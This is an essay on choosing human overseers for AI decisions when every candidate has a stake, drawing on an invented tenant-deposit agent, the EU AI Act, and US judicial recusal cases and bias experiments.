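# Who should oversee an AI decision when every available overseer has a stake in it

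## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people the power to approve, change, stop or reverse an AI system's decisions. Lawmakers and companies rely on it to catch errors and to keep somebody answerable for the result. Much of the debate concerns whether overseers can do the job. A separate problem is that they may gain or lose from the decision they are checking. Judges, arbitrators, doctors, auditors and company directors faced this problem long before AI existed, and their professions have rules for it.

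### An invented example: the deposit agent

In an invented case, a company lets 600 flats and uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself instead of only giving advice. When a tenant moves out, the agent compares photographs from the start and end of the tenancy, reads the lease, and decides how much of the deposit the landlord keeps. It deducts 420 euros from one tenant's 1,500-euro deposit for repainting a hallway. The tenant thinks the marks in the hallway are ordinary wear, which the lease allows.

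Everyone available to check the 420-euro deduction has a stake in the result. The landlord knows the flat but keeps whatever the agent deducts, and the tenant wants the money back. The software vendor that built the agent gets no share of the deduction, but it wants the landlord to renew the contract, and a landlord may well drop an agent that recovers less than a rival's. The vendor employs a human reviewer who sees every deduction above 300 euros before it reaches the tenant. The reviewer has no interest in the hallway itself, but the vendor measures reviewers on cases closed per hour, and confirming a deduction takes one click while overturning it takes a written explanation. The local tenants' association offers to hear complaints, but it represents future claimants as well as this one, so it gains from any ruling that narrows what counts as damage, even if this tenant did ruin the wall.

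Every possible overseer has a stake in the decision, meaning anything they gain or lose from its outcome, such as money, a job, reputation, loyalty, or a past position to defend.

The landlord's approval shows that the agent satisfied its customer, but it is almost no evidence that the agent treated the tenant fairly. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the landlord approves 99 of every 100 justified deductions and 95 of every 100 unjustified ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a deduction is justified by only 99/95, or about 1.04. An objection would be far more informative, cutting those odds to a fifth of what they were, because landlords rarely object to deductions that benefit them.

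The following names for the parties also apply to other cases. The *user* is the person or organisation whose instructions the AI system acts on, here the landlord. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use. Here that is also the landlord, but the two roles are often separate. When a bank runs a chatbot, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. The *developer* is the organisation that built the system, here the vendor. A *third party* is anyone the decision affects other than the user, deployer or developer, here the tenant. An *overseer* is any person or body with the power to approve, change, stop or reverse the system's decision, or whose ratings train the system. If the vendor retrains the agent on landlords' ratings of its deductions, the landlords are overseers even if they never review a single case.

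### When overseers act, and how they fail

Overseers differ in when they can act. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) calls someone a first-degree overseer if their involvement could have changed the system's initial output. A doctor who weighs an AI's suggested diagnosis before deciding on treatment is one, and so is the reviewer who sees the hallway deduction before the tenant does. A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor or an appeals body, can only correct the output afterwards. Meta has both. Its moderators help decide whether a Facebook post comes down, and its Oversight Board can put the post back, as it did in 2022 with a cartoon about the Colombian police.

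When a system is fully automated and nobody looks at individual decisions, people still influence them through the system's design. For example, whoever chooses the fraud score at which a card payment fails determines many refusals that no person ever sees. For this reason, Laux would decide case by case whether developers count as overseers. In the deposit example, the engineer who set how dark a scuff must be to count as damage probably had more effect on the 420 euros than the reviewer did. A search for stakes should therefore include the people who design the system.

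The remedy also depends on when the overseer steps in. The reviewer, who works for the vendor, can stop a bad deduction before the tenant loses any money. The tenants' association is independent of the vendor, but it hears about a deduction only if the tenant complains, and by then the landlord already has the money.

Laux also distinguishes two ways oversight fails. Overseers may lack competence, which includes trusting the machine too much (automation bias), distrusting it even when it is more accurate than they are (algorithm aversion), and not understanding how it works. Or they may have harmful incentives, which for Laux include shortage of time and boredom as well as self-interest. An auditor who hopes for repeat business from a developer, for example, has a reason to go easy on it. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen industry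 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Two reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance, and six described a conflict between fairness and profitability. Because the researchers recruited people through their own networks, the counts show that the pressure exists in some places but not how common it is.

The distinction matters because training, the usual remedy, improves only competence. A course on interpreting damage photographs would help a reviewer who cannot tell a scuff from a gouge, but it would not change the reviewer's hourly target.

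For incentives, Laux borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight:

- Justification: whoever sets up the oversight explains why it should work, with evidence of how overseers actually perform.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none depends on one client for repeat work.
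- Collective decisions: several people decide together, so that one person's bad motive does not settle the matter.
- Limited competence of institutions ("competence" here meaning legal power): no single overseer holds all the authority, and overseers can check one another.
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom bad oversight harms can complain, appeal or sue.
- Transparency: outsiders can find out whether a human really took part, how, and with what results.

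Laux expects these principles to help against harmful incentives but is less sure of their effect on competence. Rotation may even lower competence, since auditors need time with AI systems to become good at vetting them. Rotation and limited powers apply only to overseers who correct decisions afterwards, so they don't apply to the vendor's reviewer. The six principles come from democratic theory and are meant mainly for public bodies, though Laux thinks private firms could use them. The list is not based on experiments, and Laux calls for more research on how incentives affect overseers' performance.

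### The maxim against judging one's own case

The same distrust is much older in law. The principle *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be judge in their own case, goes back to Roman law, and English judges made it a basic requirement of a fair hearing.

One concern about an overseer with a stake in the decision is accuracy. In the London Review of Books article *When should a judge not be a judge*, the former judge Stephen Sedley quotes James Madison's 1787 warning that a man's "interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison's concern applies to honest people too, since someone who gains money from each mark of damage in a photograph can try to be fair and still see more damage.

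The other reason is public confidence, as an English case from 1968 shows. A Mr Lannon sat on a committee that set rents for certain flats while his father was negotiating over rent with one of the landlords concerned. The committee set the rents lower than the tenants themselves had expected. The Court of Appeal found no evidence that Lannon was actually biased but set the decision aside. Lord Denning reasoned that justice depends on confidence, and that reasonable people would have thought the decision-maker was biased.

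Concerns about accuracy and confidence call for different evidence. Anyone worried about accuracy can compare an overseer's decisions with the right answers, and might let a landlord keep deciding if he judges hallways well. Good results don't resolve the concern about confidence, because the tenant sees only that the person who kept the money also decided who should have it. Courts have turned both concerns into tests for when a stake disqualifies a judge.

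*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". Public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers, and in Vermeule's view this is sometimes right, because impartiality is one good among several. In the deposit case, the landlord and the vendor know most about the flat and the software, and a stranger would need time and money to catch up. If removing everyone with a stake leaves only people who know nothing, the tenant may be no better off. This does not make the landlord a good judge of the hallway, since the landlord can supply evidence without having a vote. But it does mean that finding a stake does not settle who should decide. Sometimes everyone who could decide has a stake, and courts then let an interested judge hear the case under what they call the rule of necessity.

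### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers (the Act calls them providers) to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. *Article 26* of the same text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Article 14 mentions competence, training and authority only for remote biometric identification, where two people with these qualifications must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

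Neither article requires the overseer to have no stake in the outcome, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff for oversight. If these rules applied to the deposit agent, the landlord could satisfy the wording by appointing its own finance manager, whose bonus is tied to deductions, as long as the manager understood the system and had the authority to overrule it. Having that authority would not give the manager a reason to use it.

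Two provisions come closer to independence. One requires two people to check biometric matches, which Laux suggests reading as a guard against bad incentives, although both people may work for the same deployer. The other requires police to get authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, when they use biometric identification to search recorded material for a particular suspect. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review, but police don't need it when first identifying a potential suspect. This is the only provision in Article 26 that requires someone other than the deployer to approve a use.

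Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, find a related gap: the Act spells out technical measures such as interfaces, but Article 14 does not explicitly mention organisational ones. This risks putting the burden on the appointed individuals, "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They argue that the deployer's freedom to organise should come with a duty to work out and test the overseers' tasks first.

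One could argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 already rules out overseers who profit from the harm. Under the article, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a person who profits from the harm is hardly an effective guard against it. That reading is plausible, but the authorities have yet to adopt it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), later guidelines will cover the requirements themselves, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The technical standard on oversight was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency.

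Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, the nearest thing in the Act to a current duty about overseers is its rule on staff knowledge of AI. The same amendments softened that rule from a duty to ensure AI literacy to a duty to take measures that support its development.

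EU data protection law, which applies today, gives people a right to human intervention when a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is fully automated. Under the official guidance that Corrêa and colleagues cite, the test is again power and skill, as the person who intervenes should have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act would probably not cover the deposit agent even in 2028, because the Act's list of sensitive uses, *Annex III*, does not include a private landlord's deductions. The list does include AI that helps a judicial authority apply the law to facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The oversight rules could therefore cover software that helps an arbitrator hear the tenant's complaint but not the software that deducted the money.

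### The order of the decisions

Whoever chooses the overseers therefore has to deal with their stakes without much help from the Act. The decisions have a natural order, because each narrows the choices for the next:

1. Find everyone who can approve, change, stop or reverse the system's decision, or whose ratings train it, and write down what each gains or loses.
2. Decide which of those stakes should remove an overseer from the decision.
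3. If every candidate would have to withdraw, decide who may act anyway and under what conditions.
4. Consider an outside arbiter, and settle who selects and pays that person or body.
5. Where interested overseers remain, combine ones whose interests pull in different directions.
6. Check whose ratings train the system, and correct for what the raters gain.
7. Give the affected person an appeal to someone other than the first decider.
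8. Decide which cases the system should pass to another overseer before it acts, and to whom.
9. Test whether the overseers' decisions follow their stakes.

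## Deciding which stakes disqualify an overseer

Lawyers call it *recusal* when a decision-maker withdraws from a case because of a stake in it, and *disqualification* when a rule or another person forces the withdrawal. Both require someone to know what the stakes are, so whoever chooses the overseers should first list each candidate's stakes.

### Listing the stakes

A table can compare the stakes, with a row for each possible overseer, including the people who designed the system. Each row records what that person gains or loses if the decision stands, and what they gain or lose if someone reverses it. The stake is the difference between the two. A reviewer who earns the same salary either way still has a stake if reversing the decision takes ten minutes of typing that upholding it doesn't.

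The row should also record how directly the gain follows from this decision, and whether the person has an earlier decision to defend. For the 420-euro deduction from the tenant's deposit, the result looks like this:

| Candidate | If the deduction stands | If someone reverses it | How direct | Earlier decision to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Keeps 420 euros | Returns 420 euros | Direct: cash from this case | Chose the agent |
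| Tenant | Loses 420 euros | Gets 420 euros back | Direct: cash from this case | Has already called the marks ordinary wear |
| Vendor | A satisfied customer | A customer with a reason to try a rival | Indirect: builds up over many cases | Built and sold the agent |
| Vendor's reviewer | One click | A written explanation and fewer cases closed that hour | Direct but small | None at first; their own confirmation if the case comes back |
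| Engineer who set the scuff threshold | Threshold goes unquestioned | Evidence that the threshold is wrong | Indirect: reputation | The threshold itself |
| Tenants' association | No help for future claimants | A narrower idea of damage, which helps future claimants | Indirect: spread over many tenants | Its public positions on wear and tear |

A stake that looks small in one case can be large over a year. AI systems make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so it's usually worth working out the yearly figure too. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 150 tenants move out each year and the agent keeps 200 euros from each on average. A landlord with the final say on deductions then controls 30,000 euros a year. If a reviewer has a target of twenty cases an hour and explaining a reversal takes six minutes, each reversal takes the time of two cases.

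### The legal tests

Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code is the main American statute on when federal judges must step aside. *Judicial Disqualification* (Geyh, 2010) reprints and analyses it. The statute contains two tests, and the Constitution adds a third, which also binds state courts.

One part of section 455 automatically disqualifies a judge if the judge, a spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest, "however small", in a party or in the subject of the case. This applies even if the judge feels impartial or both sides want the judge to stay. The statute exempts shares held through a mutual fund that the judge doesn't manage. Courts do not count a remote or contingent benefit as a financial interest, and such a benefit disqualifies a judge only if the outcome could substantially affect it. Anyone with a list of shareholdings can apply the rule without accusing the judge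 of anything, but it removes some judges who would have been fair.

Another part of section 455 disqualifies a judge from any case in which the judge's "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Courts ask what a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would think, so this observer test covers friendships, former clients and remarks outside court. The parties may agree to keep the judge if the judge first fully discloses the problem on the record. The test protects public confidence directly, but it relies on judges to decide what a reasonable member of the public would think of a judge.

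The constitutional test requires a judge to withdraw when the risk of actual bias is too high. Courts assess that risk for the average judge in that position, not the individual judge. The test is a minimum that courts use to undo judgments other rules failed to prevent, so someone choosing overseers in advance can and should set a stricter standard. The cases are still useful because they show which stakes disqualify a judge even under the minimum standard.

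### Money for the decider and money for the institution

The US Supreme Court case *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned Pugh, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people. He could try liquor offences from anywhere in a county of more than half a million people, without a jury. He was paid court costs, $12 in Tumey's case, only when he convicted. These payments came to $696.35 between May and December 1923, about $100 a month on top of his salary. The village also kept part of the fines, and Pugh had told residents that he would continue the "Liquor Court" if the village needed the money. Tumey asked Pugh to step aside, but Pugh refused, convicted him and fined him $100.

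The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that some mayors would not let $12 influence them, but held that a procedure denies due process if it could tempt an ordinary person acting as judge to convict without enough proof.

Someone overseeing an AI decision is in Pugh's position if they earn more when it goes one way. Examples include a reviewer who gets a bonus for every deduction they uphold and a vendor that charges the landlord a percentage of what the agent recovers. The landlord's position is worse than Pugh's because the landlord keeps the whole sum.

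The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, took no personal share of the fines he imposed. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) the Supreme Court still reversed two traffic convictions, because the mayor was responsible for the village's finances and his court brought in a large part of its revenue. That share was between 37 and 51 percent in each year from 1964 to 1968, by the opinion's figures. Two justices dissented because the mayor had no direct financial stake, and they preferred to look for unfairness case by case.

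Under the reasoning in *Ward*, the landlord's finance manager could not oversee deductions, even on a fixed salary, if deductions help fill a budget the manager is responsible for. A right of appeal would not fix this. When Ohio argued that a convicted driver could have a completely new trial in another court, the justices replied that this would not weaken the mayor's incentive to convict, and that a defendant is entitled to a neutral judge from the start.

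Working for the institution that receives money from a decision does not always disqualify an overseer. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction by the mayor of Xenia, who earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted. He also had little control over the city's finances, because he was one of five commissioners and a city manager shared the executive work.

The vendor's reviewer falls somewhere between Monroeville and Xenia, with no responsibility for revenue but an hourly target to meet. The vendor can remove this stake, so it would be a mistake to go straight to disqualification. It could require a written explanation for confirmations as well, or stop counting cases per hour. Bonuses are just as easy to change, unlike a landlord's interest in their own money.

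### A debt to one side, or a decision to defend

The Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) concerned a judge who had reason to be grateful to one side. A West Virginia jury had ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, the state held elections for its highest court, and Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million supporting a challenger, Brent Benjamin. This was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent, and three times what his own campaign committee spent. Benjamin won with 53 percent of the vote. He refused three times to withdraw from Massey's appeal, and twice joined a 3-to-2 majority that threw out the verdict.

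By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that Benjamin should have withdrawn, because Blankenship had come close to choosing the judge in his own case. The majority considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to the rest of the campaign spending, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing, since anyone could foresee that the winner would hear the appeal. It did not try to establish whether the money had decided the election, and nobody alleged a bargain between the two men.

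The parallel in AI oversight is an interested party choosing the overseer with a particular dispute already in mind. For example, after the tenant complains about the hallway, the vendor might move the complaint to the one reviewer who has never overturned a deduction. That reviewer may have no financial stake, so the problem is how the case reached them. A table of stakes won't show this unless it also records who assigned the overseer and when.

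The dissenters in *Caperton* thought the standard too vague to apply, and Esenberg's *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down* (2010) argued that the lack of guidance would tempt litigants to challenge judges in prominent cases. The complaint is fair for a constitutional rule that covers every elected judge in the country, but it has less force for a company or regulator writing its own rules, which can avoid the question by assigning cases at random or fixing the assignment before any dispute arises.

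The stake in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) was a judge's earlier role in the case, not money. In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then district attorney of Philadelphia, approved a prosecutor's written request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly three decades later a lower court found that the prosecutor had hidden evidence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He declined to withdraw, gave no reasons, and joined the decision that reinstated the death sentence.

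The Supreme Court held that former prosecutors may not judge a case if they personally played a significant part in one of its critical decisions. The risk of bias is too great, because such a judge may be "psychologically wedded" to the earlier decision and want to avoid appearing to have been wrong. Pennsylvania argued that Castille, the former prosecutor who had judged this case, had only read a memo of a page and a half. The Court rejected that argument, partly because Castille had campaigned for office on having sent 45 people to death row. The Court also rejected the argument that the state court would have reached the same result without his vote, because a judge can influence colleagues while they deliberate.

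This case also drew dissents, which the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* recounts. Chief Justice Roberts objected that Castille had never ruled on the question before the court, which was whether the prosecutor had hidden evidence. Justice Thomas pointed to the old common-law view that only a direct financial interest disqualifies a judge. Roberts has a point that the question was different, but a ruling that the sentence rested on misconduct would have reflected badly on the office Castille ran and on a decision he had made, and that seems enough to make a person defensive.

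A stake in one's own earlier decision may be the easiest kind to overlook in AI oversight, because the people who know a system best have usually made decisions about it. The engineer who set the scuff threshold should not rule on whether it treated this tenant fairly. A reviewer who confirmed the deduction should not hear the complaint about it, and a manager who approved the agent's release is a poor choice to decide whether to withdraw it. All three can still explain to someone else what they did and why.

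Disqualification should extend only to people who were personally involved, or a developer would have nobody left who understood the product. Geyh describes a tax-evasion case in which the judge had been a federal prosecutor in the same district when the defendant was indicted. The appeals court let the judge stay on the case because nobody had shown that the judge took part in the prosecution.

### What a bright line catches and misses

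The automatic rule was most expensive in a price-fixing case against cement makers. Nevels's *Bias and Interest*, a 1985 law review note, discusses it alongside a case about tribal land. Judge C. A. Muecke had spent thousands of hours over five years on the cement litigation. In January 1981 someone compared his financial disclosure with the list of 210,235 possible members of the group bringing the claim, and found that his wife owned shares in seven of them. If the claim had succeeded in full, she would have gained at most $29.70, and perhaps only $4.24.

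Muecke wrote that he withdrew "for the sole reason that the law, as written, says I must". An appeals court reluctantly agreed. The case then reached the US Supreme Court, where four justices withdrew because they had the same type of interest. Too few justices remained to decide the case, so the ruling stood. Muecke's successor disagreed with him about whether so many buyers could sue as a group, and ended the group claim. All but one of the plaintiffs eventually dropped out.

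In the land case, the Chitimacha tribe of Louisiana asked Judge W. Eugene Davis to withdraw. Davis owned property in the tribe's historical territory. One defendant was a former client, and others were relatives of his former law partners. His old firm represented a defendant in other matters and was still paying him for his share of the partnership. He had also worked as a lawyer and notary on some of the disputed land. None of this counted as a financial interest in a party, so the automatic rule did not apply. The district's chief judge rejected the challenge under the observer test, and an appeals court agreed.

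The appeals court reasoned that the payments from the old firm did not depend on the firm's current profits, and that the tribe had not described Davis's earlier land work in enough detail. Nevels still finds it hard to justify a system that removes one judge because of thirty dollars but keeps another who has a lifetime of connections, and proposes holding financial interests to the same standard as appearances.

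The amounts of money are not consistent either. Nevels cites two judges who stood to gain as ordinary utility customers, one by $12 to $31 a year and the other by a single refund of $70 to $100. Appeals courts kept both on their cases because a customer's hope of a lower bill is not a form of ownership.

Most of the damage in the cement case came from discovering the judge's interest late, so the case is weak evidence that the automatic rule needs a minimum amount. Had someone compared the two lists in the first week, another judge could have taken over with little disruption. Congress later softened the rule for late discoveries. A judge who has already put substantial time into a case may sell the interest and stay, unless the outcome could substantially affect the interest's value.

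For AI overseers, the automatic rule works well for interests that can be listed in a register, as long as somebody checks the register before assigning the case. The rule can cover direct shareholdings in the vendor, bonuses tied to outcomes, and being a party to the dispute. It would also bar an outside evaluator who owns a single share in the developer. The rule can't cover loyalties, friendships or careers, which need the observer test, applied by someone other than the overseer.

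### How stakes sway people who mean to be fair

The legal tests are based on the assumption that a stake can influence someone trying to be honest. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested this by having pairs of students negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same file and predicted how much a real judge had awarded, up to 100,000 dollars. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close.

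When students knew their side before reading the file, those playing the plaintiff predicted about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap shrank to about $7,000, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Students had nothing to gain by exaggerating their predictions and could lose the bonus, so they probably believed what they wrote. These differences suggest that knowing their side while reading changed how they interpreted the evidence.

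In a later experiment by members of the same group, students who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case failed to settle 4 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the others. Asking the vendor's reviewer to write down the tenant's best argument before confirming a deduction might similarly help, though professional reviewers may not respond as bargaining students did.

A common alternative to disqualifying overseers is to have them disclose their stake. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse. Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly, with advice from other students who could study the jars closely. The estimators were paid for accuracy. Advisers who were also paid for the estimators' accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate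 was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know this, and about $24 if they did.

The estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who did not know. One explanation is that advisers felt free to exaggerate after disclosing the conflict. The sums were small and the advisers were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to paid professionals. The result is still a reason not to rely on a notice on the tenant's screen that the reviewer works for the vendor. Section 455 uses disclosure differently, because parties who are told of the problem can refuse the judge, while the estimators could not replace their adviser and the tenant cannot replace the reviewer.

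There is less evidence on people who oversee AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. Their own preferences about gender and nationality also affected their choices, about as much with AI advice as without.

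The researchers then held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, and the main experiment paid people according to how well their chosen applicants performed, so it did not test for it. But if the attitude is at all widespread, changing the reviewer's hourly target will not be enough to make them neutral between the tenant and the vendor's customer.

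### Who should rule on a recusal

Pugh, Benjamin and Castille each ruled on the challenge to his own participation, and each stayed on the case. Benjamin had examined his motives and found nothing improper, and in *Caperton* the Supreme Court did not question his sincerity. But a judge can misread his own motives, and nobody else can check the result. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, quotes a similar remark from the *Williams* opinion: "Bias is easy to attribute to others and difficult to discern in oneself."

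This applies to judges too. The Brennan Center for Justice (2015), a law and policy institute that filed a brief supporting Williams, cites a survey in which nearly 88 percent of federal magistrate judges thought that at least half of their colleagues were overturned by higher courts more often than they were.

The same brief counts at least 22 states where another judge decides a recusal request or can review the decision, including at least 14 where this applies to the highest court. The brief is advocacy and its count dates from December 2015, but the arrangements it describes are useful models. In Illinois, a different judge hears the request from the start. In Georgia, the challenged judge checks only whether the request is timely and sufficient on its face, then passes it on. Other states let the challenged judge refuse, but require written reasons that an independent judge can review.

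The Georgia model needs care because a preliminary check can turn into a ruling. Geyh recounts how this happened in federal courts. In 1921 the Supreme Court held that a judge could not rule on the truth of a party's sworn claim of bias, and had to withdraw if the claim was sufficient on its face. Lower courts then read "bias and prejudice" so narrowly that they found many claims insufficient. An overseer who receives a challenge should therefore only forward it, with the relevant row of the table.

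Whoever rules on a challenge to an overseer should also choose the replacement. In *Caperton*, two of Benjamin's colleagues stepped aside before the rehearing, and Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose their replacements.

If judges are easy to challenge, parties will use challenges to get rid of those they dislike, as Justice Scalia warned in his *Caperton* dissent. An AI deployer can still grant doubtful requests, because replacing a reviewer who has spent three minutes on a decision about a hallway wastes far less work than replacing a judge who has spent five years on a case. Several states go further and let a party remove one judge without giving a reason. If the tenant and the landlord each had one such challenge, neither could keep replacing reviewers until they got a favourable one.

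In the deposit case, the reviewer's manager should not rule on the reviewer's recusal, since the manager works for the same vendor and is probably accountable for the same target. The ruling requires only the table of stakes, not knowledge of paint or leases, so one person outside both companies could handle it for many landlords. That person would have to disqualify the landlord and the tenant because of the money, and the engineer because of the threshold. The vendor wants its contract renewed, its reviewer works for the vendor, and the tenants' association has future claimants to consider, so a reasonable observer could doubt the impartiality of all three, and nobody in the table would be left.

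## What to do when everyone would have to step aside

Courts sometimes face the same problem as in the deposit case, when every judge who could hear a case has a disqualifying stake in it. The *rule of necessity* lets a judge with a stake hear the case if every possible substitute has the same stake and someone has to decide it. The law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019) traces the rule to England in 1430.

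### Judges who ruled on their own pay

*United States v. Will* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the salaries of the judges deciding it. The Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a sitting federal judge's pay. In four consecutive years from 1976, Congress stopped or cut cost-of-living raises for senior officials, including judges. Thirteen district judges in Illinois sued on behalf of federal judges across the country. The first suit went to a judge who had taken office too recently to belong to the group making the claim, but the Supreme Court accepted that even this judge, like all the justices, had an interest in the outcome.

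The justices held that Section 455, the disqualification statute, did not require all the judges to withdraw, although it seemed to. In their view, the statute exists to move a case from one judge to another, and no disinterested judge was available. Every district judge shared the interest, and the Chief Justice could not send the appeal to a lower court with disinterested judges, as he can in some cases. If everyone withdrew, the parties would lose their right to a court and the public might never learn whether the pay laws were valid. The Court concluded that a judge in this position has a duty to decide the case despite the interest.

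The judges won their claim for two of the years and lost it for the other two, when Congress had acted before the raises took effect. One of the lost raises was 7.1 percent, worth about $5,100 a year to a justice earning $72,000. It is mildly reassuring that the justices ruled against themselves on that much money. But nobody knows what judges without a stake would have decided, so the result can't show that the justices were neutral.

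Congress had given the judges in *Will* their stake, but in another case the plaintiffs gave the judges one by suing them. Daniel Pilla and Jerome Daly claimed a constitutional right to have non-lawyers represent them in court. They sued the American Bar Association, the Chief Justice, four of the other eight justices, every appeals judge in their federal circuit, nearly all its district judges, and members of Minnesota's supreme court. All three judges who heard their appeal were defendants.

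Writing for the three judges in *Pilla v. American Bar Association*, Henley (1976) reasoned that disqualification rules are meant for ordinary cases, in which another judge can step in, and hardly apply when a plaintiff deliberately does something that might disqualify every federal judge in the country. He relied on the maxim that "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". The trial judge, Reynaldo Garza, was one of the few district judges the plaintiffs had not sued. He thought they had left him out because they expected his sympathy, but he dismissed their complaints.

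A tenant should not be able to disqualify every reviewer at the vendor by filing a grievance against each one. With AI, the company itself probably causes the shortage of neutral overseers more often, by putting every reviewer on an hourly target or paying the whole staff a bonus when deductions rise. It should have to drop the target or the bonus before it can argue that reviewers with a stake must decide because no one else can.

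### The conditions for pleading necessity

The first condition is that no substitute exists, and courts often work hard to find one. After a man tried to bomb the federal courthouse in Chicago, the appeals court there removed the local judge and then withdrew itself. A New York judge ran the trial, and appeals judges from another circuit heard the appeal. In a 1925 Texas case, every member of the state supreme court belonged to the fraternal society that was suing, so the governor appointed three women as a special court. In 1978, the whole Delaware Supreme Court was disqualified from an appeal. The governor could have appointed temporary judges but preferred to seek new legislation. The court waited, but set a date on which it would hear the case itself if the matter was still unresolved.

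The candidates must also have the same interest, because otherwise it matters which of them decides. Wiggin and Dana describe a suit over how federal courts in Virginia paid public defenders. A judge brought in from another circuit refused to withdraw, because every federal judge had the same institutional interest in the payment system.

The deposit case fails this condition because the landlord has far more to lose than the vendor's reviewer. The fact that everyone has a stake does not justify letting the landlord decide.

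Finally, the matter must be one that someone has to decide. Vermeule doubts that this was true even of the judges' pay. Federal courts decline to hear many cases they have the power to hear, so their supposed duty to decide everything is a "phantom". If a pay claim can only go to a court biased in the claimants' favour, perhaps the judges should have to seek their raise from Congress like anyone else. The only justification Vermeule finds plausible for hearing these suits is that they stop politicians from punishing judges through their pay, which also protects the public.

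A shortage of substitutes also tempts people to stretch the rule. Justice William Rehnquist refused to withdraw from a 1972 Supreme Court case about an army surveillance programme, although he had testified to Congress about the programme for the Justice Department. He reasoned that he had a duty to sit because his withdrawal might leave an important legal question unsettled. Nobody can replace a Supreme Court justice for a single case, but his eight colleagues could still have heard this one. A company with only two trained reviewers will also be tempted to call a stake too small to matter.

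### Whether an AI decision has to be made now

A court generally can't refuse a case just because it would rather not decide it, but an organisation that deploys an AI system usually has other options. It can postpone the decision until it finds a better overseer. It can exclude that type of decision from the system's role and have the system only collect the evidence. Or it can choose a reversible action, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it. An organisation that pleads necessity should therefore first explain why none of these would work. Saying that the system was designed to decide at once doesn't explain this, because the organisation chose the design.

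Delaying a decision until a neutral overseer is available usually favours one side. A customer who has to pay for a house by five o'clock loses out if the bank's fraud system holds the transfer past then to wait for a neutral reviewer. A welfare office that postpones a claim pays the claimant nothing in the meantime.

The Supreme Court's procedure has the same effect, because the ruling below usually stands when fewer than six justices can sit, as it did in the cement case. This was the government's concern in a later case about judges' pay. In *Reply Brief for the United States*, Waxman, the government's chief advocate, argued that only the Supreme Court could reconsider its 1920 ruling on the subject, which had favoured judges. The government was asking the justices to sit even though it had the most to fear from judges with an interest in higher pay. Under Vermeule's suggestion that such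 cases might not proceed, the government would have remained bound by the old ruling.

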